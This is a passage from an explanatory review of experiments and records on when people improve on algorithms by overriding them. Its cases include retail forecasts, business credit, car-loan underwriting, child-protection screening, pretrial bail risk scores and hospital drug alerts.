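The later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm for some products, while the company left other products fully automated. The adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

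| | Vetoing removals (2020) | Adjusting forecasts (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What merchants could change | The algorithm's output | A forecast fed into the algorithm |
| Unit of randomisation | Stores | Products |
| Number of products | Over 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Overall effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect on new products | Gain of more than 23% | Much larger gain than on established ones |
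| Effect on established products | Loss | Gain on high-margin products, no clear effect on the rest |

Both experiments probably took place at the same retailer. Each was run at a car-parts chain, they share two researchers, and George Mason University mentioned that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working on further experiments with their first retailer. If so, a difference between companies can't explain the opposite results, but the second experiment doesn't show that the benefit for new products holds at another firm. The data seem to be separate, since the company randomised different things in each experiment and the merchants made different kinds of change.

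Product age explains a lot within each experiment, but not why the overall results differ. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment (about 3%) were new. Merchants in that experiment also raised profits on established products with high margins, while overrides on established products lost money in the earlier experiment.

The form of the override may be a better explanation. A buyer who vetoes a removal rejects the algorithm's whole decision about that product, while a merchant who raises a forecast by 15% changes one input to reflect what they know, and the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation. The merchant can also make a small change in response to a small doubt, which a yes-or-no veto doesn't allow. This is a hypothesis, because neither experiment compared changing the algorithm's input with changing its output.

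Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment makes forecasts more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η).

Every adjustment adds some noise, var(η). It reduces the total variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½·var(η), so the merchant must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to outweigh that noise. A merchant with real private information may still not manage this. These merchants' adjustments added 2,361 of variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so the total variance fell by about 1,768.

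The 20% of products with the highest margins accounted for about 97% of the total profit gain from merchants' adjustments, and in two of the lower-margin deciles the adjustments clearly reduced profits. Yet merchants adjusted nearly the same share of established products whether margins were high (82%) or low (79%).

Incentives may also matter, though neither experiment varied them. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a non-random study of a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. They probably shouldn't have overridden the model in 38% of all decisions, which leaves about 10% in which they overrode it correctly. In about another 10%, they failed to override it when they could have improved on it. On these rough figures, h was about 50% and f was nearly as high,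 so the managers did hardly better than if they had overridden at random.

Managers did better with new products and volatile demand, and worse under pressure from independent store owners. Managers said these owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they reduced stock 37% of the time for independent stores, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The reductions for independent stores often left out parts that would probably have sold.

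In another retail experiment, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023, *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*) compared three degrees of human involvement in demand forecasts for about 1,888 products, on the theory that accuracy depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how far ahead it extends. That emphasis on uncertainty fits the results for new car parts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers can override algorithmic prices, to measure how these overrides affect commercial performance.

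### Lenders with a slider

Many companies let their customers pay later, which makes them lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders, with close to 500,000 borrowers between them. The lenders subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each borrower and recommended a credit line. In late November 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended amount. They could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The lenders didn't know they were in an experiment.

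The experiment compared more discretion with less, because the control group already had some. Before the slider appeared, actual lending differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, although many firms required staff to justify departures or get approval. Lenders with the slider increased their deviations by 18% more than the control group did. They moved credit between borrowers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total.

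Their borrowers' late payments then fell by 13% more than the control group's. The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

Where several lenders competed for the same borrower, discretion made repayment worse, but the lenders with the slider also had a much larger increase in sales orders. They may have accepted more risk to win business, a goal not included in a model trained only to predict late payment. Their overrides were therefore not necessarily mistakes, and whether they improved outcomes depends on whether they are judged by repayment or by sales.

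Costello and colleagues followed repayment for only two months and did not register their subgroups in advance, so the finding about obscure private firms is less secure than the overall finding. However, it agrees well with the spare-parts results, because in both cases people helped most where they had information missing from the algorithm's data.

### People against a machine in car lending

The largest lending experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each loan application to either a human underwriter, who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or an automated system. About two million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

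Jansen and colleagues found that automated underwriting produced 10.2% more profit per loan than human underwriting (2.7 percentage points on a base of 26.4%) and 6.8% fewer defaults (1.6 percentage points). People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where one might have expected human judgement to be most useful.

But difficulty alone is a poor reason to hand a decision to a human, because the person may know nothing extra about a hard case. Costello's lenders dealt with their borrowers regularly and learned things that weren't in the model's data. An underwriter considering a stranger's application for a used-car loan has mostly the same information as the model, and a complicated file is harder for a person to weigh up.

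Incentives account for part of the gap. The lender placed restrictions on risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters had to outbid other lenders to win a loan, and they approved a suspicious number of risky borrowers just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

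No one in this experiment overrode an algorithm. Jansen and colleagues explain that the human underwriters sorted applicants into risk tiers using printed guidelines, while the algorithm used the same risk factors in an equation. Some of the algorithm's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing, which the underwriters could have matched if the lender had shown them the algorithm's figures. The experiment did not test how well they would have done with the algorithm's recommendation and a right to change it.

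### Child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested the effect of algorithmic advice rather than the right to override it. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have minutes for each family and investigate about 30%. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

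The score summarised the family's history with the agency, most of which the workers could have looked up. It didn't account for the new allegation, which the workers had just heard and knew was missing from the score. The score and the workers' own information could therefore both inform the decision.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.068). Their score on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The results are promising, but the statistical evidence is not strong.

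Teams with the score seem to have improved outcomes by choosing better which children to investigate. They did not carry out more investigations, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, but the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than those the other teams decided not to investigate. Their notes referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them the work of piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on what was new.

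Almost all the benefit was in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Car-loan underwriters did worst on complex cases, but they had no algorithm to help them and little information of their own.

Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone. They instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better. This estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because it depends on assumptions about children whom the workers and the algorithm would have treated differently.

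### A judge with and without a risk score

The pretrial experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, also randomised advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as, to its authors' knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation to either release the person without a deposit or require cash bail.

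The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. Only the disagreements in the second group are strictly overrides, and 162 of those 232 were more lenient than the recommendation.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues show how randomisation avoids the problem of selective labels. An error is either releasing someone who then misbehaves or requiring bail from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can observe which bail decisions were unnecessary, but their number can be expressed as a subtraction. If W is the number of people in the group who would behave if released, the number of unnecessary bail decisions is W minus the number of people the judge released who behaved.

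In a made-up example, a judge decides whom to release from two groups of 1,000 people, and sees the score for only one group. W is the number of people in each group who would behave if released. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave and 140 do not. The errors are the 140 people wrongly released plus the W − 560 wrongly detained. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 behave and 130 do not, so there are 130 + (W − 590) errors. W is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The score has therefore prevented 40 errors.

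In the real data, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The algorithm never decided cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the range was enough to show that always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made, with or without the score, so the judge's overrides improved on the algorithm.

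The algorithm's main fault was that it recommended cash bail too often, in over a third of cases, while the judge required it in about a quarter. A higher threshold for recommending bail might have narrowed the gap without any overrides. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge, and other judges may be worse. *Man and machine* (2026) compares the result with Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

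### New products as a substitute for a crisis

Nearly all these experiments took place in calm conditions. The child-protection trial began in November 2020, during the pandemic, but by then schools had at least partly reopened and reports of maltreatment had returned to at least 80% of their usual level. Its teams worked quickly both with and without the score, so the trial doesn't show how hurry affected their judgement. Emergencies also disrupt experiments, and Grimon and Mills mention a trial of a similar tool elsewhere that could not detect effects on children, partly because of COVID.

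New products are the closest parallel to a crisis in this evidence, because an algorithm has little relevant history for either. In the later spare-parts experiment, the automated forecasts had an average squared error of 5.98 for new products and 2.26 for established ones. Merchants' adjustments cut the error for new products to 2.35, nearly matching the error for established products, which did not change.

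The comparison is probably too favourable to people, though. A merchant with a few new products among hundreds of familiar ones has time to think about them and can ring a supplier who knows how they are selling. In the first weeks of a pandemic, demand for every product may change at once, and the supplier may know no more than the merchant. Non-random evidence on car loans does suggest that human underwriters began to outperform automated ones after the pandemic began, but no experiment has randomly given or withheld the right to override during such a shock.

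## Court records of judges overruling bail risk scores

Courts rarely let researchers randomize which judges see a risk score, so most of the evidence on judges' overrides comes from ordinary court records. These records cover many judges, while the Wisconsin trial had only one. But they have a selective labels problem, meaning that researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

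After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, require money bail, or refuse release. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Some scores predict only one of these, such as the court attendance score described in the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), which uses the eight factors that best predicted attendance in 1.6 million cases.

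In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. The judge's report also contained facts the tool didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decided from this report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

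The judges could overrule the tool for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released, including those held because they couldn't pay bail, and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same place and time got a judge almost at random. If one judge's released defendants got into more trouble than another's, the difference therefore came from the judges' choices, apart from chance.

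Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes. If a judge released everybody, the share of her defendants who went on to miss court or get arrested again (*misconduct*) would be the average risk of all defendants, including other judges' defendants, because they come from the same pool. The method also works without such a judge if enough judges come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line reached 14.7%, their estimate of the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone.

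They then repeated the exercise for only those defendants whose risk scores fell below a given cutoff. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.0% with a cutoff that would release the safest 80% of defendants, and 11.5% with one that would release the safest 69%. They used nine cutoffs to plot the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate against its release rate.

The last step compares each judge with that curve. If a judge released 80% of defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, while the algorithm could have released as many with a 13% rate, the judge's overrides added 3 percentage points. A judge who ranked defendants as the tool does but was stricter would still fall on the curve, so the comparison tests only how well judges rank defendants by risk.

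### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, which is 15% of the mean rate and about 300 extra incidents a year. After correcting for chance variation in each judge's record, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

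A judge who released people by lottery would have a misconduct rate of about 14.7% however many she released. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, so on these figures the judges chose a slightly riskier group than a lottery would have. But the gap of 1.2 points is hardly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, which is 1.0. Small changes in the method move the lottery figure a good deal:

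| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

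Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every version. The claim that most did no better than chance has much weaker support, and for missed court dates alone it is wrong.

Whether overrides appear to help also depends on how they are measured. Judges released 3,142 people against the tool's advice, and 71% of them neither missed court nor got arrested again. If jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing someone who commits misconduct, those overrides did more good than harm. Angelova's comparison doesn't count that leniency in the judges' favor, because it lets the algorithm release just as many people. Ben-Michael's team compared the Wisconsin judge with the tool's actual recommendations, which were too harsh, and this may partly explain why the judge did better.

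Judges are much less able to reduce errors with overrides towards jail. An estimated 13.8% of the people the tool would have released would commit misconduct. If wrongly jailing someone counts as much as wrongly releasing someone, jailing some of these people reduces errors only if the judge is more than six times as likely to pick a person who would commit misconduct as one who wouldn't.

### What the better judges did differently

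Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

The researchers then divided the judges into 43 who very probably did worse than the algorithm and 19 others. The misconduct rate among defendants released by the 43 was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, while the rate for the other 19 judges was 1.5 points below it. Years of experience, gender, race, party, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict a judge's group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, possibly because police work trains people to decide fast, but the researchers don't consider this a clear explanation.

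The two groups of judges overrode the tool at similar rates for similar-looking defendants, and they responded similarly to prior arrests, drug charges and probation. They differed in what else they knew or noticed.

To isolate the effect of factors outside the recorded facts, the researchers trained models to imitate the better and weaker judges from those facts alone. The models kept the judges' habits but left out everything else, including private information, mood and distraction. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model by about 1.7 points, so whatever they added to their habits was useful. The weaker judges did about 2.8 points worse than their model, so they would have improved by applying their habits mechanically.

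The reports show some of what the better judges added. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release a person with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither strongly predicts misconduct. Weaker judges also gave too little weight to charges of violence against an adult, which do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on race.

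The better judges also ordered drug treatment, supervision and no-contact conditions more often, and money bail less often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, part of these judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions about whom to release. An algorithm that only sorts people into release or jail could not have produced that part of the advantage.

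### After a shocking case

The same records show how judges reacted to one form of pressure, the arrest of a released defendant for homicide, rape or another serious violent crime. Such an arrest is of little use in assessing the next defendant, because these crimes are rare and a different judge usually made the decision to release.

Angelova and colleagues followed 51 judges for four shifts before and four shifts after their first such case, with nine judges who never had one as a comparison group. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points on average (standard error 1.7). The drop was largest in the second shift, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth. The mix of defendants had hardly changed, since a model of the judges' usual behaviour predicted a drop of only 0.3 points.

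Much of the change came from overrides. Judges normally jailed about 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, and this share rose by about 5 percentage points after the shocking case. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the two groups is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.064), and the evidence for it is weaker still for overrides alone (p = 0.246). There is good evidence that judges as a whole reacted, but only suggestive evidence that the better judges were unaffected.

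Among the people whom judges still released, the misconduct rate fell by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 2.5. This is only weak evidence that the extra caution failed to prevent misconduct. Even if the additional people jailed had been twice as risky as the average released defendant, which would be well-aimed caution, the misconduct rate among the rest would have fallen by only about 1 point, too little for this test to detect.

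The better evidence of overreaction is that the change faded within four shifts and applied almost entirely to non-white defendants. A judge who had learned something real about risk would have no reason to forget it so quickly or apply it so selectively. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the recent case was easy to recall, which makes similar events seem more likely than they are.

The shock here affected the judges and did not change the algorithm's accuracy. The pandemic could have tested both kinds of stress together, but this court temporarily stopped using the tool in March 2020, when its staff could no longer interview defendants in person, and the data end that month. The main New York and Kentucky records, which cover 2008 to 2013 and 2021 to 2023, also do not include the emergency jail releases of spring 2020.

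### Aims that a risk score leaves out

A judge who seems to predict badly may have other goals. She might worry about violence far more than about missed court dates, try to narrow racial gaps, or hesitate to jail a parent. The law in the city Angelova studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so such a judge would still fall short of her legal task, but it would be wrong to call her a poor predictor.

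The researchers tested several of these possibilities. If judges cared mostly about violence, they should have done better when only violent arrests counted, but they did slightly worse. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society made almost no difference. Among defendants with the same risk, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. Those judges also tended to be the more accurate judges, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy does not explain the poor results. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

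These checks work only for traits in the records. A judge who is lenient with people caring for a sick relative would still count as a poor predictor if those people often miss court.

Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) develops a test that gives judges more benefit of the doubt. It checks whether any private information, combined with any preferences based on a few listed traits, could justify a judge's decisions. The test compares defendants whom the judge has no reason to favour over one another, such as young people of the same race, and sorts them into ten groups by predicted risk of missing court. If the judge predicts well, the people she releases from one group should be no riskier on average than the people she jails from another. If 40% of those she releases from the riskiest group miss court, but at most 25% of those she jails from the safest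 group would have done so, no private information could justify both choices. The 25% limit comes from more lenient judges, who released some defendants of the same kind.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the city between 2008 and 2013. At least 20% failed. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too similarly.

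This 20% is consistent with Angelova's 90% because it is a minimum, and a judge can pass the test while still predicting less well than an algorithm. The 20% also depends on the list of traits being complete. If the list omits marital status and married people miss court more often, the test may wrongly count a judge's reluctance to jail them as an error.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier analysed the same New York data in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They compared the judges with an algorithm they had built themselves. The judges had not seen its predictions, so the results concern how well judges predict risk, not how well they override advice. According to *Man and machine*, the simulations suggested that the algorithm could cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a predicted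 risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk ones facing serious charges.

When stricter judges jailed more people, they chose them from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. As in Angelova's study, a model that copied the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a key problem is that judges treat noise as signal.

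*Man and machine* reports that in Rambachan's simulations, a statistical rule improved on the judges where they made systematic mistakes. Replacing all human decisions gave better or worse results depending on how one weighs time in jail against missed court dates, so the simulations do not make a case for replacing every judge.

### Departures in New York and Virginia

Judges in New York have continued to override risk scores at high rates. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants, and judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

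In the violent felony cases, judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. This gap of 17 percentage points shrank to 9 after the researchers accounted for other differences between the cases. For non-violent felonies, judges followed the recommendation 72% of the time in the Bronx and about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. They note that 90% of the people who received this recommendation and were free before trial attended every court date. But this figure is again subject to the selective labels problem, because judges may have released the people who seemed most reliable, and those they held might have attended less often. State law also directs judges to consider some factors that the score leaves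 out. The figures don't show that judges rejected the tool's advice, since some may never have looked at it.

Outcome data also suggest that many overrides achieve little. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that judges who often followed a tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges jailed many people without reducing crime.

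Sentencing is harder to evaluate because a judge may properly consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. *Man and machine* describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time, the opposite of what growing automation bias would produce. Departures were related to offenders' age, employment and marital status, generally toward leniency, and to race, with longer sentences for Black offenders.

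Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending would have been slightly higher. Whether the overrides made things worse depends on how much extra crime one would accept in exchange for less imprisonment. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have behaved like released offenders with the same score.

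### Recommendations as protection from blame

Judges may also override or accept a recommendation for reasons unrelated to prediction. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that added recommendations to the risk scores judges already saw. In June 2011, judges began to receive a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but no new recommendation for high-risk defendants.

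After the change, decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, in the cases with the new recommendation, compared with the high-risk cases. For cases close to the cutoff, Albright gives a similar percentage increase in one version of the paper and 30% to 40% in another. The change gave judges no new information about risk, so it should have had no effect if they used the tool only to predict behaviour.

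Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for mistakes. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public can see the mistake. A judge who followed an official recommendation can share the blame with the legislature behind it, while one who overrode a recommendation to detain takes all of it. The data fit this account but don't measure blame directly.

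Fear of blame could also have contributed to the overrides that followed shocking cases in the city Angelova studied. A judge who has just seen another judge's release go badly wrong may grow more afraid of making the same visible mistake, even if her estimate of the next defendant's risk hasn't changed. Better information about risk would do little to prevent such overrides.

Kentucky judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations for lenient bail, perhaps because they expected less political cover for doing so. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

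## Hospital records of overridden alerts

Hospitals record overrides in more detail than courts do, because prescribing software logs each alert and what the doctor did next. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, using rules that the hospital may buy from a supplier. If a rule matches, an alert appears before the doctor can sign the order. She can then change the order, cancel it, or override the alert by going ahead.

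Overriding an alert takes a click or two. In the intensive care units covered by *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), doctors could override an alert without explanation or pick one of six reasons, such as "Will monitor" or "Patient tolerated before".

Selective labels affect these records too. After an override, the patient usually gets the drug, so any harm can show up in the chart. When a doctor follows an alert, nobody learns whether the drug would have been safe or whether the patient was worse off without it.

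### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers usually judge overrides by reading patients' charts. Two reviewers, often pharmacists, apply criteria fixed in advance, and a third person settles disagreements. In the "inaccurate warning" study, overriding an allergy alert counted as inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, had not since taken it without a reaction, and was not undergoing desensitisation. Overriding a kidney alert counted as inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the doctor had not adjusted the dose.

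Reviewers who judge overrides by the same criteria agree closely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues, found agreement scores between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that the criteria are clear, but reviewers using a different set can still reach the opposite verdict on the same override.

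Reviewers in the "inaccurate warning" study found none of 15 drug-interaction overrides appropriate. A larger study, apparently of the same six units and over some of the same months, found 82% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. The 15 were unusual because the doctors had called correct warnings inaccurate. But the reviewers had also counted any risk of harm against the doctor, however rare the harm.

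### Most allergy overrides are right, most kidney overrides are not

Across Poly's 23 studies, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts.

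Poly's review includes two studies by Nanji and colleagues. In a 793-bed teaching hospital, doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. In outpatient care, doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate.

At these rates, clinicians would override 526 of every 1,000 outpatient alerts, about 279 of them rightly and 247 wrongly. They would make about 32 more correct decisions than if they obeyed every alert. That gain disappears if missing a real warning is at least 1.13 times as harmful as obeying a pointless one.

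The reviewers examined only overridden alerts, so the records aren't enough to calculate h (the share of wrong alerts that doctors overrode) or f (the share of correct alerts they overrode). If doctors were right to accept all 474 of the other alerts, h was 100% and f was 34%. If they should have overridden all 474, h was 37% and f was 100%.

The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate differs greatly between types of alert, which the averages don't show. The table gives this share for Nanji's two studies and for two studies of intensive care at a single Boston hospital.

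| Alert about | Outpatients, 2009–11 | Inpatients, 2009–12 | Intensive care, 2009–11 | Intensive care, 2016–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded allergy | 92% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| A drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| The patient's age | 39% | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 27% | 88% |

Overriding an allergy alert is usually right because allergy lists contain many errors. In the "inaccurate warning" study, one patient's reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. Another patient's record of a heparin allergy included the salt water that the heparin came in, so salt water also triggered an alert. In 30 of 48 cases, the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. The doctor had information that the software lacked in all these cases, but staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy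 entries during the patient's stay in intensive care.

The share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on the alert software. For kidney alerts in intensive care, that share rose from 27% in an earlier study to 88% in a later one because the alerts had become worse, and there is no sign that the doctors had improved. In 2015 the hospital replaced its own carefully tuned system with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides in the later study concerned routine minerals such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged.

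The 12% for outpatient interactions is the least reliable figure in the table. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction overrides in primary care over the same three years and judged 68% of them appropriate, although it sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most. The gap is so wide that using any single appropriateness rate to measure how well doctors override would be unwise.

### Drug harm in intensive care

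Intensive care is a harder test of overrides because the patients are very ill, take many drugs and process them abnormally. Wong, Amato and colleagues studied the Boston hospital's older system in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). Among 366 sampled overrides after which the patient received the drug, they found seven drug injuries. Injuries were more likely when the override was inappropriate.

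Wong's team then tracked patients in six units from July 2016 to April 2017, under the new system. Doctors overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The reviewers examined 2,448 of these overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. A possible or definite drug injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

A small share of bad overrides can therefore do a large share of the damage. If a share w of overrides is wrong and each wrong one is r times as likely to lead to harm, wrong overrides account for

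w·r / (w·r + 1 − w)

of all the harm. With w at 18.4% and r at 6, that is 58%, so fewer than one override in five would account for more than half the injuries.

Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 injuries followed. Given the two injury rates, about 80 of these overrides must have been inappropriate, with about 13 injuries among them. The other 43 or so injuries followed appropriate overrides. "Appropriate" means that the risk was worth taking, so some injuries are to be expected even when doctors choose well. On these figures, the inappropriate overrides caused about 11 avoidable injuries, which is the number beyond what would be expected from as many appropriate ones.

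Most of the 56 injuries are also uncertain, since reviewers classed 52 as only possible. Thirty-six were a lengthening of the heart's electrical cycle, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but which the patient may not notice. In the worst case, a patient whose cycle was already too long and who was taking an antipsychotic received the sedating antidepressant trazodone despite a warning that it interacted with an HIV drug. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later, but the reviewers judged the override only possibly related.

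Sicker patients take more drugs, set off more alerts and suffer more injuries whatever their doctors do, which makes it harder to tell whether overrides cause harm. The sixfold difference in risk remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays that were 2.25 days longer, but the overrides may not have caused this, because a longer stay allows more time for both overrides and injuries.

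### Why doctors stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. Doctors may have too many useless alerts to sort through, or a particular alert may lose its effect through repetition. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders, for example that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

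Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit. If that effect compounds, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague will accept them about a third as often (0.7³ = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The pattern was similar but weaker for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. Once they had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time.

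The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference. Time pressure may still have mattered, because annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was, and the records had no information on interruptions. Newly introduced reminders did not generally lose their effect. Only one of six showed an early peak and then a decline, and it was for flu vaccination, which patients may have had elsewhere. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

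These results compare different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Still, overload from useless alerts fits the New York data better than simple boredom does.

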